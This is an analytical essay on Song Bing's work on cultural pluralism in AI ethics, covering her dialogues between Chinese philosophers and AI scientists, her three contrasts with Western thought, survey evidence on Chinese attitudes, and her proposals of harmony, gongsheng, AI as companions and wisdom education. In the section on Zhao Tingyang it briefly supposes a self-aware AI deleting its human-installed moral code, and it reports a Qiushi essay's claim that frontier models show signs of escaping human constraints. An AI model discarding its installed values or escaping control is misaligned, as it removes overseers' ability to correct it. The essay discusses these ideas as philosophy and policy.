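# Song Bing on cultural pluralism and cross-cultural cooperation in global AI ethics

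## Who is Song Bing, and how has she brought Chinese and Western thinkers together on AI?

Song Bing (Song is the family name) directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a US-based non-profit that supports research on large political and technological changes. She spent most of her earlier career as a lawyer and banker. Since late 2017 her centre has brought AI scientists together with philosophers, most of them Chinese, to discuss what AI means for human beings and which values it should serve. Song edited two books from those meetings, one in Chinese and one in English. She has also argued that the basic values underlying the world's AI rules, which she calls foundational values, should come from Chinese and other traditions as well as Western ones.

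That puts her on one side of a dispute in AI ethics. Universalists hold that one set of principles, such as human rights, applies to AI in every culture. They can point to a good deal of agreement on paper. At a forum in Hangzhou that Song's centre co-hosted, the computer scientist Yao Xin cited a count of 101 guidance documents on AI that governments, universities and companies issued between 2010 and 2020. "Transparency" was a keyword in 86 of them, and "justice and fairness" in 82, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*.

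Cultural pluralism is the view that several moral traditions should help set the values for AI, with none as the default. Pluralists doubt that shared keywords amount to shared values. The organisers of a 2023 conference in Cambridge, whose statement of purpose appears in the University of Bonn's *Many Worlds of AI*, argued that the apparent consensus hides wide disagreement about what words like "fairness" mean. It may also leave out values central to cultures that had little part in the drafting. Pluralists can still seek common rules. The organisers saw airing disagreements as a first step towards shared frameworks, and Song's centre hopes for a value system that is both "pluralistic" and "globally shared", in the words of the Berggruen Institute's *Berggruen China Center at Peking University, Beijing*, though it is not obvious how one system can be both.

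Song draws her Chinese ideas mainly from Confucianism, Daoism and Chinese Buddhism. Confucianism goes back to Confucius (551–479 BCE) and concerns how people should live with one another. It centres on benevolence, righteousness and family duties. Daoism takes its name from the *dao*, the "way" that runs through heaven, earth and human beings. Its classic thinkers, Laozi and Zhuangzi, advised people to live in accord with nature and adapt to change. Buddhism arrived from India during the Han dynasty (206 BCE–220 CE). Buddhists hold that the world we perceive is impermanent and that all sentient beings are equal. The three traditions differ greatly, but in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Song follows the philosopher Thomé Fang in stressing that they all treat self-cultivation, lifelong work on one's own character, as the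 starting point for social good.

### From capital markets to philosophy

Song began her career in academic and policy research, publishing on administrative law, competition law and comparative procedural law, and then practised for many years as a capital markets lawyer, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Bing Song*. She went on to spend more than a decade at Goldman Sachs China. She was general manager of Goldman Sachs Gao Hua, a joint-venture securities company in Beijing, and also chief operating officer and general counsel for the bank's China business, according to the South China Morning Post's *Song Bing*. In 2023 she still sat on the board of Goldman Sachs (China), according to Caixin's *宋冰*.

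Song attributed her change of direction to an interest in "big issues" and a loss of interest in a "normal" professional life. She gave this explanation in *Bing Song*, a short question-and-answer for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. She said she was hopeful because existential risk had galvanised people across genders, cultures, religions and political camps. She also called for more inclusive and "non-confrontational" thinking, which she associated with women, and wanted people to question the dominance of men in shaping how humanity approaches the world.

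In May 2026, the Berggruen Institute listed Song Bing as Senior Vice President and Director of its China Center. Some sources wrongly call her the institute's president. The centre has had a base at Peking University since December 2018, and its work goes well beyond AI. It funds fellowships, runs a seminar series and has invited speakers including Peter Singer, Jared Diamond and the historian Wang Gungwu. Song and Liu Zhe signed the centre's annual letter at the end of 2025. *Berggruen Institute China 2025 Annual Report* (Song and Liu, 2025) lists the year's projects, including one on the "Metaphysics of AI" and another on consciousness across cultures.

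### The dialogues and the two books

Song explained why her think tank brings engineers together with scholars of the *Book of Changes* in the abstract of a 2025 lecture, which appears in *第7回 学術フロンティア講義* (2025), an event notice from the University of Tokyo's East Asian Academy for New Liberal Arts. She wrote that the institute treats disruptive technology as a philosophical event. Her example was printing, which changed not only how people did things but also how they understood knowledge, truth and themselves. If AI is a similar disruption, one has to ask what a human being is before listing rules for its use, and the old traditions have plenty to offer on that question.

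The dialogues began in late 2017. *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the Berggruen Institute's announcement of the first book, lists the questions the centre put to its guests. What is the core of humanity, and how is it changing? What ethical framework, "if any", would suit relations between humans and machines? If AI is to carry or learn human values, which ones? The last question was about the future direction of Chinese philosophical research, so the organisers wanted the dialogues to benefit philosophy as well as engineering.

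One of the larger meetings took place at Peking University in late March, almost certainly in 2019, between the opening of the centre there and the publication of the book. Sixteen scholars spoke, among them Chinese AI specialists and philosophers from several countries. According to the Berggruen Institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*, the philosophers raised the questions and the scientists gave technical replies. The scientists thought the most urgent task was to write a digital ethics. Participants worried about algorithmic bias and the dominance of great powers in AI, but the group did not regard AI as an existential threat at that time. They were more concerned about the slow blurring of the line between person and machine as AI became part of daily life. They also looked beyond the three traditions to Mohism and Legalism, two other ancient Chinese schools. The institute's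 account attributes almost none of this to named speakers, so it is a poor guide to who disagreed with whom.

The Chinese book shows the range of views better. Citic Press published it in early 2020, with 17 contributors and more than 300 pages. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, among the most wary, called his chapter "The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble". Zeng Yi wrote instead about building a harmonious society of humans and AI. Yao Zhongqiu went further and titled his chapter 人工智能，吾与也, roughly "AI, my companion". He took the wording from the Confucian thinker Zhang Zai (1020–1077), who wrote that all people are his siblings and all things his companions.

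In her introduction, according to the institute's summary, Song reported that Confucian scholars seemed the most alarmed about AI, because robots that care for the elderly, or that people form attachments to, threaten a morality built on bloodlines and family norms. Yet in his chapter Yao, himself a Confucian, found in the same tradition a reason to welcome AI into the human circle. So there is no single "Confucian view of AI" to compare with a Western view, and anyone who wants Confucian values in global AI ethics has to specify which Confucians they mean.

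Springer published a shorter English version in 2021, with nine contributors besides Song. Comparing the Chinese contents with the list in *New Book*, a post on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, shows that eight of the original 17 contributors, including Zhao, are also in the English version. The ninth, Roger Ames, was new. Yao and Zeng are not in it, so English readers could read Zhao's warning but not the chapter that first applied Zhang Zai's idea to AI. Song has since taken up that idea under the name "universal camaraderie", and she credits Yao for it on a slide of her Tokyo lecture, Song (2025), in *Ideas for a Changing World*.

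The books involved Western thinkers less than the institute had planned. In 2020 it hoped to publish part of the Chinese volume together with contributions by Western philosophers. The publisher's summary of the English volume, Song (2021), refers to "nine leading Chinese philosophers". This is slightly inaccurate because Ames and Stephen Angle are Western scholars, though both made their names as specialists in Chinese philosophy. No contributor to the English volume writes mainly as a representative of a Western tradition. The book mostly relates Chinese philosophy to AI and treats Western thought as familiar background.

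### Conferences and lectures

Western speakers had a larger part in the public events. Song's centre and the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence hosted the Hangzhou forum on 6 June, probably in 2021, judging by the topics. It was the third in an annual series on AI ethics "from a global perspective". The institute's account covers nine talks, none of them by Song.

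Two of the nine bear directly on her project. Tobias Rees, who then led another Berggruen programme, argued that European scholars invented the concept of "the human" as separate from nature and machines in the early seventeenth century. He thought machine learning undermines this concept because intelligence no longer belongs to humans alone. An AI ethics that takes the concept for granted may therefore be misdirected, and Rees saw in this a chance for East and West to think together. Peter Hershock of the East-West Center in Hawaii reached a similar conclusion by distinguishing tools, which a person can decline to use, from technologies, which are whole systems of practice that nobody can opt out of. He thought codes of conduct may handle the misuse of tools, but that the risks of the wider system call for "ethical diversity", with many cultures and generations deliberating together.

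The other speakers mostly discussed topics familiar at any Western conference: Google's dismissal of the researcher Timnit Gebru, company ethics boards, and data protection law. Their talks suggest that "Chinese" and "Western" AI ethics overlap more than some accounts imply.

Hershock appeared again at "Many Worlds of AI", which the universities of Cambridge and Bonn organised at Jesus College, Cambridge, on 26–28 April 2023. He sat on a panel about relational philosophies with Robin Wang, a Daoism scholar and contributor to both of Song's volumes, and Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo. Song's centre co-organised the panel. She gave the keynote on the evening of 27 April, under a title that referred to "sparks of ideas" from East Asian philosophies for AI ethics, according to the programme in the Berggruen Institute's *Many Worlds of AI*. The modest title suited the conference, whose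 organisers had warned against treating cultures as fixed and separate blocks. Other sessions covered African ubuntu ethics, Māori principles, Islamic ethics and caste in India, so Chinese philosophy was one source among many, as a pluralist should want.

On 30 May 2025, Song lectured at the University of Tokyo on how to rethink the relation between humans and things, including AI systems. The lecture was part of a series about the world thirty years from now. Konomi Niimoto, a research assistant, reports in Niimoto (2025), in *[Report]7th Academic Frontier Lecture Series 2025* that Song said simply fearing AI is not productive, and that people can use it as a mirror to study their own worldviews.

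Her other appearances are less well documented. The Asia Global Institute at the University of Hong Kong listed her as a speaker at its Asia Global Dialogue in a biography written before September 2021. The Berggruen Institute's page on her lists POLITICO's AI Summit without a date. Neither source includes her remarks, so they show whom she was meeting but not what she thinks.

### On how Americans and Chinese see each other

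Song's interest in cross-cultural understanding extends beyond AI. In mid-2020, when the pandemic and the Hong Kong protests were in the news, she wrote an opinion article for the South China Morning Post, *US-China tensions are clouding how Americans and Chinese see each other*. She argued that China has absorbed democracy, individual rights and the rule of law as "Western elements", but that older values such as unity, stability, self-restraint for the collective good and harmony still influence it, so Western values alone are a poor standard for judging the country. She added that this does not make reports of abuse and overreach of power false, but that readers should ask whether they come with enough history and context.

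In the second half of the article, on whether Chinese people understand Americans, she was more confident. Educated Chinese read Western media, have relatives in the United States and buy translated books. She counted more than 16,000 books translated from Western languages in 2018. They see greed and deep social rifts in America but admire its openness and inventiveness. By contrast, she called the "general American perception" of China hopelessly mired in caricature.

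This comparison is unfair because she compared educated Chinese with Americans in general, and one would expect educated people to do better in either country. She also wrote that biased Western coverage had led many in the Chinese elite to question their aversion to state-run media, but she did not consider how censorship affects their view of the world. Still, the article shows an attitude that she also brings to AI ethics. She objects to using Western values as the only standard, though she does not reject them.

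### Which texts speak for her

Song has written essays, edited books and given talks on AI, and the texts differ in whose views they present. The *Noema* essay mostly reports the views of other Chinese philosophers. Parts of it match, nearly word for word, the institute's 2020 summary of her introduction to the Chinese book, and she makes a plea of her own only near the end. Her introduction to the English volume, "How Chinese Philosophers Think About Artificial Intelligence", is also a survey, but it contains some of her own argument. It includes a passage on what foundational values should cover, which Di Toro quotes at the start of an article on Chinese AI ethics in the journal *mediAzioni*. The ethics network Globethics republished the introduction, as Song (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and Chinese philosophers*.

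Song's later works are better sources for her own view. They include the Tokyo lecture and her chapter "Universal Camaraderie" in the Berggruen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Relations*, where she proposes that people think of AI systems as companions within a human ethical order. She also co-edited *Gongsheng Across Contexts* (2024), a collection on the idea that beings exist within and shape one another, though it too mostly presents other people's views.

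## Why does she think Western frameworks alone are not enough?

Song first objects to who writes the rules. Early in her 2021 introduction, she observed that many international organisations and scientific communities were campaigning to make their own principles the norm for everyone. As an example, she wrote that the European Union's February 2020 white paper on AI showed a determination to "export European values across the world". Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, quotes the passage and finds Western documents on AI ethics more assertive in tone than Chinese ones.

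Di Toro also notes that every party, not just Europe, proposes its values for the whole world. China's foreign ministry, for example, addressed its 2022 position paper on AI ethics to all countries. People who think a principle is right usually want others to adopt it, so proposing values for everyone isn't obviously a fault, and Song needs a further reason to object.

Song's reason is partly that the debate is lopsided. She wrote in the *Noema* essay that few if any of the Chinese philosophers' discussions of AI had reached Western-language media. Di Toro found 151 articles on AI ethics in China's main academic database for the first half of 2025 alone, so a lack of material does not explain the gap. Di Toro adds that Chinese scholars writing on AI ethics constantly refer to Western philosophy, while European and North American authors show very little interest in Confucianism or Buddhism.

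Song also thinks the dominant frameworks take for granted that humans stand above the rest of nature and that ethics should start from the self-contained individual. People who hear only from their own tradition may not notice that these are assumptions. She never sets this out as a formal argument, so readers have to piece it together from the introduction and the essay. But the frameworks do make these assumptions. The EU's 2019 guidelines, for instance, give human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy".

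Western environmental ethicists have criticized the idea of human supremacy for half a century, and communitarian and feminist philosophers have likewise criticized the idea of the self-contained individual. It would therefore be too strong to call these assumptions unexamined in Western thought as a whole. Song's point is more convincing as a claim about the people who draft AI principles, few of whom seem to draw on those critics. If so, Western thought could also supply part of the remedy.

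### The three contrasts

In her *Noema* essay, which probably appeared in June 2020, Song explains what Chinese thought would add. She describes three lines of thinking that differ sharply from Western ones. She thinks they partly account for the "much less panic" she saw among the Chinese than among Westerners about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

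She first contrasts anthropocentrism, which puts humans above nature, with non-anthropocentrism, which makes them part of it. The second view is based on the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination manual that shaped both Confucianism and Daoism. It is the source of the trinity of heaven, earth and man, in which people flourish only if they follow the laws of nature. Laozi wrote that man follows the earth, the earth follows heaven, heaven follows the *dao*, and the *dao* follows its own nature. Zhuangzi held that heaven, earth and man were born together. Buddhism goes further, holding that all sentient beings are equal and share the Buddha's nature.

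The contrast with Western anthropocentrism is clearest in Buddhism and Daoism. Confucianism is more modestly non-anthropocentric, giving humans a special role but not ownership of the world. It counts humans as one of only three basic constituents of the universe, and Song says they have a "unique ability" to learn from nature and spread the *dao*. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, thought a kind heart set people apart from beasts.

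Song thinks this should make people calmer about AI because humans have always lived alongside beings more capable than themselves in some respects. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so a digital being could be one more "super-being". In the same part of the essay, however, she argues that AI is not a natural development, so respect for natural ways of life means that people should guide it and sometimes suppress it. She reports that many philosophers in China advocate this. The premise that humans belong to nature evidently doesn't settle whether to welcome AI or restrain it.

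Song next contrasts the *I Ching*'s view that reality is fundamentally constant change with the static "being" she associates with European thought. Mencius praised Confucius as the "timeous sage", who taught what suited the moment and avoided dogma. Song also cites Zhuangzi's advice on adapting and the Buddhist doctrine of impermanence. She uses the term "humanistic dynamism" for the Confucian idea that people should anticipate and manage change, and quotes Richard Wilhelm, the German missionary who translated the *I Ching*, as saying that "There is no situation without a way out."

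That attitude works well for unemployment or a lost war, but it helps less with existential risk, because extinction has no way out. Someone can accept that the world changes and still be terrified of a catastrophe.

Her last contrast is self-cultivation, from which many Chinese philosophers conclude that humans should examine themselves before worrying about machines. On this view, people may be "the crux of the problem", since they can't build morally sound AI without being ethically responsible themselves. Song builds on this in her closing call to replace zero-sum competition, the drive to maximise wealth and "unbridled individualism". But it is the weakest of her three explanations for calm about AI, because anyone who believes that AI will be only as good as its makers has good reason to worry about the makers' flaws.

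### Are Chinese philosophers less worried?

Song hedges her causal claim with "probably", "likely" and "perhaps", but she is less careful about whom it covers. She sometimes describes Chinese philosophers as calm and sometimes "the Chinese" as a whole, though the evidence for the two groups is different.

Some philosophers fit her account well. Li Chenyang, who contributed to the 2021 volume, argues that AI will end humanity's claim to a special status, and that Daoism can accept this more readily than many philosophies. But Song's own essay opens with worries about lost autonomy, lost purpose and tinkering with the human genome, along with Confucian alarm over family ties and care of the elderly. Gan Chunsong, another contributor, also worries about education. In Di Toro's summary, Gan argues that learning makes people human through joy, frustration and the bond between teacher and pupil.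 A machine without emotions can supply none of these, so in his view handing education to AI would destroy its social function.

Zhao Tingyang is a counterexample to Song's claim even if it covers only existential risk and not these worries about social life. ChinAI's *The Bostrom of China*, a newsletter issue about one of his essays, likens him to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence. It quotes a political philosophy professor who calls Zhao "very influential" in China.

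In his chapter for Song's volume, Zhao argued that self-awareness, not greater ability, would make AI dangerous. He thought a self-aware machine with free will would treat any moral code that humans had installed as a virus and delete it. He considered a self-destruct program that the machine could not remove, but admitted that even this might fail. He concluded that the only sure protection was to ban the development of an all-powerful AI capable of reflecting on itself. He thought humans were safe for the time being because existing machines could not invent new rules. According to Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhao argued in a 2022 book that only a political system covering the whole world could manage such risks.

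Zhao is an awkward case for the "less panic" claim because he, like Song, argues from the *Book of Changes* but reaches a more alarmed conclusion. He takes from it the idea of *shengsheng*, roughly the flourishing and continuation of life. In his view, ancient inventions such as ploughs, boats and houses served that end, but a technology that could wipe out the species violates it, so nobody should build one.

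Song also mentions in passing a plainer reason for calm, which is that many of the philosophers did not believe machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence. People of any culture could share that forecast. Progress in AI should help distinguish the two explanations, because calm based on the forecast should fade as machines improve, while calm based on Daoism should last.

### What the surveys show

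There is certainly a gap between the Chinese and American publics, however. Zilan Qian collects the main figures in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. In Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index*, more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI was more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. In a 2025 report from KPMG Australia and the University of Queensland, 88% of Chinese respondents used AI intentionally, compared with 48% of Americans.

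The Stanford figures come from Ipsos polls in 30 countries, and some have changed quickly. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 9 percentage points in China, 12 in Germany and 10 in France, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Ancient philosophy can't explain a 12-point rise in three years, though it could still explain why China started higher.

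A rough test of that is to compare China with its neighbours, several of which share parts of its heritage. Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of people in China were excited about AI. In Singapore, where most people are ethnically Chinese, 61% were excited and 58% were nervous. In Thailand, a Buddhist country, 77% were excited and 61% were nervous. In South Korea, which has a long Confucian history, 74% were excited, but 55% expected AI to make the job market worse and only 14% expected an improvement. Indonesia, which is mostly Muslim, resembles China more than Thailand or Singapore does. There, 76% were excited, and Ipsos classes the country with the less nervous ones.

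The test is imperfect because Thai Buddhism differs from Chinese Buddhism, and Singapore has its own schools, media and politics. Still, if the three traditions were the main explanation, one would expect a better fit.

A bigger difficulty is that the polls mostly cover products, jobs and the economy, and somebody can like a chatbot while fearing the AI that comes after it. A 2024 survey of students at elite Chinese universities is closer to Song's subject. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. This gives her some support, though students elsewhere might have ranked the threats in the same order. The students were not complacent about AI either, and strongly favoured regulation. A longer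 write-up of the results, also titled *Survey*, reports that 60.7% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Asked what worried them most about AI, they put existential risk third, after surveillance and misinformation.

### Other explanations for the gap

Qian thinks much of the Chinese enthusiasm is fear. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in the state sector, and people often blamed those who failed to find new work. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, in which people feel they must join each new trend or be left behind for good. The trend was once English, then coding, and in 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. Qian also attributes some of the enthusiasm to state messages about national strength and to real improvements in daily life, such as a high-speed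 rail network that grew from nothing in 2003 to 50,000 kilometres in 2025.

On this account, a person who tells a pollster that AI is beneficial may mean only that nobody can risk missing out on it. Qian points out that most survey questions can't separate these two views. An Ipsos poll is consistent with this account, as 79% of people in China said they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share of any Asia-Pacific market in the poll.

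Xue Lan, a leading scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University, also points to history, but to Western history. In a July 2026 interview translated by Pekingnology, Xue said that Europe and the United States went through the earlier industrial revolutions first and remember how painful they were, whereas the technologies were already mature when they reached China. This is hard to reconcile with Qian's account, in which China went through its own painful upheaval only a generation ago. Nobody has tested either explanation, or Song's, by asking whether Chinese people who know or value the classics are calmer about AI than those who don't. Qian and Xue do have the advantage of citing events that living people or their parents experienced.

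Others doubt that the classics were so friendly to machines. An excerpt from *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, a 2025 collection on China and AI, published by Big Think, cites Song's explanation and counters that early followers of the schools she cites often rebuked machines. The *Zhuangzi* contains a warning against "clever machines". But a tradition two thousand years old can be quoted in support of most views, and the excerpt also notes that Buddhists were among the first to adopt printing and that the Daoist ideal of effortless action arguably suits some kinds of machine learning.

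### The official mood in 2026

Chinese officials have become more openly worried about AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic were warning about. Xue called loss of control the most concerning type of risk and insisted that humans keep ultimate control of AI.

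On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026) on the challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage in an extract eleven days later.

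Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs cautions that some may mistake the essay for the journal's own view, and notes that the essay does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Even with these caveats, the essay shows that a Chinese institution can take the risk as seriously as many Western ones do, and that the calm Song described in 2020 was at least partly a product of its time. It does not prove that the Party or the public is panicking.

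### Hearing more traditions, whatever the cause of the calm

Even if the causal claim is wrong, and Chinese people like AI because of high-speed trains and a fear of being left behind, Song's case for bringing other traditions into AI ethics would lose little more than an illustration. Her case depends on whether rules meant for everyone should come from a few places, and on whether the other traditions have arguments worth hearing. Zhao's chapter suggests they do. He traces the urge to build super-AI to the modern Western idea of the human being as a self-defining subject, free of nature, history and other people. That idea is very close to the assumption Song wants to question, though Zhao's analysis leaves him far more frightened of super-AI than she is.

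Proving the causal claim wouldn't help her argument much either, because a calm population can be mistaken. If loss of control is a real danger, a philosophy that stops people from worrying about it would be a poor guide.

*The East Has A Philosophy For The Future*, a companion piece to Song's essay by *Noema*'s editor, Gardels, includes an exchange in which the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk agreed that the spirit of Daoism comes close to the outlook the world now needs. But he said Western instrumental reason had "colonized" the Eastern mind, and the old worldview "has been lost where it originated". If he is right, Daoism can hardly be keeping the Chinese public calm, though its texts are still worth reading. Song partly concedes this, writing that a human-centred mindset is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China.

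Powerful actors now share Song's complaint about exported values. Qing Yuan accuses unnamed countries of forming exclusive clubs and forcing a single standard of values on others. The essay contrasts the United States and Europe, which start from the individual, with developing countries, which it says balance individual and public interests. The excerpt in Big Think warns that talk of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese thought can easily serve business and geopolitical ends, and the same may happen to talk of plural values. Qing Yuan's position differs from Song's, however, in giving the whole developing world one outlook, whereas the philosophers in her volume disagree even about the *Book of Changes*.

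## What values and what relationship with AI does she propose?

Song set three conditions for foundational values in her 2021 introduction, in a passage that Di Toro quotes. They should address all of humanity and other beings too, "including perhaps even 'conscious' machines in the future". They should be open, inclusive and adaptive, because so many people deploy AI and related technologies, and these technologies depend on one another and often change lives in unexpected ways. They should also rest on the oneness of all beings, the idea that everything in the universe has a common origin and remains connected.

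A human rights lawyer could accept most of the first two conditions, with some hesitation about the machines. The third is much more demanding because it is a claim about the nature of reality that plenty of people reject. Christians who believe that God gave humans a special place in creation would find it hard to accept, and so would atheists who think a common origin in the Big Bang has no moral meaning. It is also an odd requirement for a pluralist who treats no tradition as the default, because it makes every value rest on a doctrine that only some traditions hold.

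Song partly answers this in her essay for UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* (2025), where she finds similar views in African and indigenous traditions as well as Asian ones. She therefore isn't asking everyone to adopt Confucianism, but these views are still not universal, even if they are widespread. Her proposal is easier to defend if she is offering oneness as a view to discuss, rather than requiring others to accept it before they can take part, though her 2021 wording is closer to requiring it.

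### Harmony and compassion

The two values she puts forward are harmony, which she associates above all with Confucianism, and compassion, which comes from Buddhism.

Confucian harmony depends on difference, whereas the English word usually suggests an absence of disagreement. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, the noble person harmonises without conforming, while the petty person conforms without harmonising. Li Chenyang, whose work on harmony Song cites, describes a process that balances differences through "creativity and mutual transformation" and needs some tension to continue. In her introduction to the 2024 gongsheng book, Song compared harmony to cooking a thick soup, whose ingredients slowly change one another.

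Song thinks people who disagree should first learn to "temper our urge to dismiss and denigrate" values unlike their own, then learn from one another and be ready to adjust, even if that requires some sacrifice. Suppose two governments disagree about whether schools may use AI to monitor pupils' emotions. Officials who took harmony seriously would find out why the other side holds its view and look for an arrangement that changes both positions, though their laws could still differ. But they would have no guidance on when to stop adjusting, and a government that regards the monitoring as a plain violation of children's rights would want that guidance before it started.

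Unequal power makes this worse, because the weaker party usually does most of the adjusting. Harmony also has a political history in China. Di Toro notes that Hu Jintao, then president, promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004. In the gongsheng book, Song complained that people often misuse the word in statements about Chinese politics. She also conceded that East Asian thought has "a general shortage of intellectual resources" for defending personal rights against the authorities, and that voicing opposition to them remains a big challenge, particularly in China.

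She turned to convivialism for help, a movement co-founded by the French sociologist Alain Caillé. Convivialists also stress that people depend on one another, but they defend each person's right to develop as an individual, and they want opponents to be able to fight without destroying each other. Here she uses a European idea to repair a weakness in the Chinese tradition, which reverses the direction of her usual pluralist argument. This makes her version of harmony considerably more attractive.

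Song quotes the Dalai Lama, who calls compassion "a feeling of connection with others" and finds no condescension in it. Buddhists distinguish compassion from pity and base it on the links between all beings and the suffering that all sentient creatures share. One way to combine her two values, though she doesn't spell this out, is to let compassion limit the compromises people make for the sake of harmony. Leaving somebody in misery would then count against a settlement, however much both sides had learned.

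Di Toro doubts that anyone can give empathy to a machine without feelings, because the Chinese concept of *xin*, or "heart-mind", includes thought, emotion and the body. This is a serious worry for philosophers who want to program Confucian virtues into robots, but it matters less for Song, who wrote in *Noema* that the best chance for human-friendly AI is for humans to become more compassionate.

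### From gut bacteria to gongsheng

The 2021 introduction discussed oneness in only a few pages. According to the Berggruen Institute, Song's centre launched a project on gongsheng, or co-becoming, in August 2021, and three workshops led to the 2024 book. The word combines *gong*, "together", with *sheng*, "life" or "growth", and is the usual Chinese translation of "symbiosis" in biology. Noema's *The Philosophy Of Co-Becoming* summarises Song's explanation that organisms are not separate individuals and that each depends on others to thrive.

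Her most concrete example comes from Zhao Liping, a microbiologist who contributed to the book. People can't stay healthy without the bacteria in their gut, and doctors can transplant these bacteria much as they transplant a kidney. Zhao therefore wants to count them as an unusual organ, one that extends into the bodies of the people we live with. Song concludes from such findings and from the three traditions that no individual is self-contained. She wants people to treat competition as a way of learning from rivals and to restrain the urge to maximise profit.

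These lessons don't follow from the biology, because symbiosis includes parasitism, such as a tapeworm living in its host. Song accepts that symbiosis expresses no ethical judgement by itself, which is why she prefers the Chinese word, with its philosophical associations. But philosophical traditions used the idea in different ways. Song says Buddhists used it to describe a world of appearances that they hoped to leave behind, and did not intend it as a source of moral rules.

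For AI, the useful part of gongsheng is the advice to look at the relationship and not only at the machine. A person who talks to a chatbot every night is changing, and the company will probably use what it learns to change the chatbot. It is a further question whether this relationship is mutually beneficial or closer to parasitism.

### AI systems as companions

Song applied these ideas to AI in 2025. She begins her UNESCO essay by arguing that technologies are "internal to humans". People and their tools have always shaped one another, and in her view AI has sped this up without changing its essence. She infers that technologies are "nothing but reflections of human consciousness and intentions". That inference looks wrong even on her own terms, because tools that also shape people are more than reflections.

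She then places AI among the *wu*, or things. The *Daodejing*, the classic attributed to Laozi, traces the "ten thousand things" to a single source, the *dao*, and Song takes the phrase to cover everything, living or not, natural or made. She defined *wu* as "tangible entities" on her Tokyo slides but included intangible ones in the UNESCO essay, which she needs to do because an AI model is mostly software. She calls AI systems "active" *wu* because they can learn, adapt, store memories and make decisions.

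Song then bases her ethics on universal camaraderie, Zhang Zai's idea that all people are siblings and all things companions. In 2020 she only reported that some Confucian and Daoist scholars were thinking of AIs as companions or friends. By 2025 she was proposing this herself, in the lecture, the essay and the chapter "Universal Camaraderie", published that September in a volume edited by Fan Ruiping and Yanto Chandra. In the UNESCO essay and the Tokyo slides, she credits Yao Zhongqiu with first applying the phrase to AI. According to Big Think, Li Chenyang also counts AIs among the wu (things) with which people can have friendly relations.

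Song cites the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who describes AI as a new "digital species" that will accompany people through everything they do. She agrees that the bond will be strong, but thinks his description leaves out how companions prompt people to examine themselves and change their behavior, which the ancient thinkers valued most. Daoists held that the *dao* is present in all things, so people come to understand it by attending to the things around them. Song therefore includes AI systems in the human moral universe, and not "solely" because they might be intelligent, conscious or able to feel pain. It matters more to her that they remind people of their duties and help them grow.

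One of her Tokyo slides features hitchBOT, a robot that travelled by asking strangers for lifts until vandals destroyed it in Philadelphia in 2015. Although the robot presumably felt nothing, anyone who winces at the story has learned something about the vandals and perhaps about themselves.

An advantage of Song's approach is that it gives people a reason to treat AI decently before anyone knows how to test a machine for consciousness. The drawback is that her main reason is human improvement. Kant similarly argued that people should be kind to animals because cruelty to animals hardens them towards other people, and most readers now think he missed the obvious point that cruelty hurts the animal. If an AI could suffer, its suffering would be the main reason not to torment it. Song's "solely" leaves room for this, but she still ranks the spiritual growth of humans higher.

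Another difficulty is that stones are also wu, so membership alone doesn't settle how much consideration an AI deserves. Zhang's wording suggests a rough order, with people as siblings and things only as companions. Mencius had a similar one: affection for family, humanity towards other people, and care for things. On that basis, a person's needs come before an AI's. However, neither thinker had to consider companions much cleverer than himself. The introduction to the volume that contains Song's chapter, *Pursuing Proper Human Relations in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), suggests that humans may be like toddlers beside very advanced AI, a relationship that "companion" doesn't quite describe.

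### Wisdom education

If AI mirrors the people who make and use it, one remedy is to educate them differently, and Song's most practical proposal is for schools to teach "wisdom education". In the UNESCO essay, she writes that existing education aims at personal fulfilment and good citizenship, and teaches knowledge, skills and moral character. She admires these aims but finds them inadequate. Wisdom education would add to the core curriculum a lifelong inquiry into what it means to be human and into the nature of the self, the mind and reality. Students would question basic assumptions instead of looking for correct answers. For example, a teacher might ask pupils who had consulted a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend what they had hoped to hear, and why they hadn't asked the friend.

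She hopes this will counter what she calls the "AI-ization of humans", the habit of measuring people against machines. In Tokyo she used two Chinese characters to draw the contrast. *Zhi* means intelligence, which she linked to competence and efficiency. *Hui* means wisdom, which includes understanding human limits and the potential to grasp the essence of the self.

Song offers no syllabus and doesn't explain who would teach the subject or how a school could tell whether it had worked. She also writes that humans can realise "transcendence and enlightenment", which a state school in a secular country might reasonably regard as religion. The philosopher Báyò Akómoláfé, whom UNESCO interviewed for the same collection, doubts that institutions can bring about such a change. He says that unlearning old habits of thought is not "the product of a good education".

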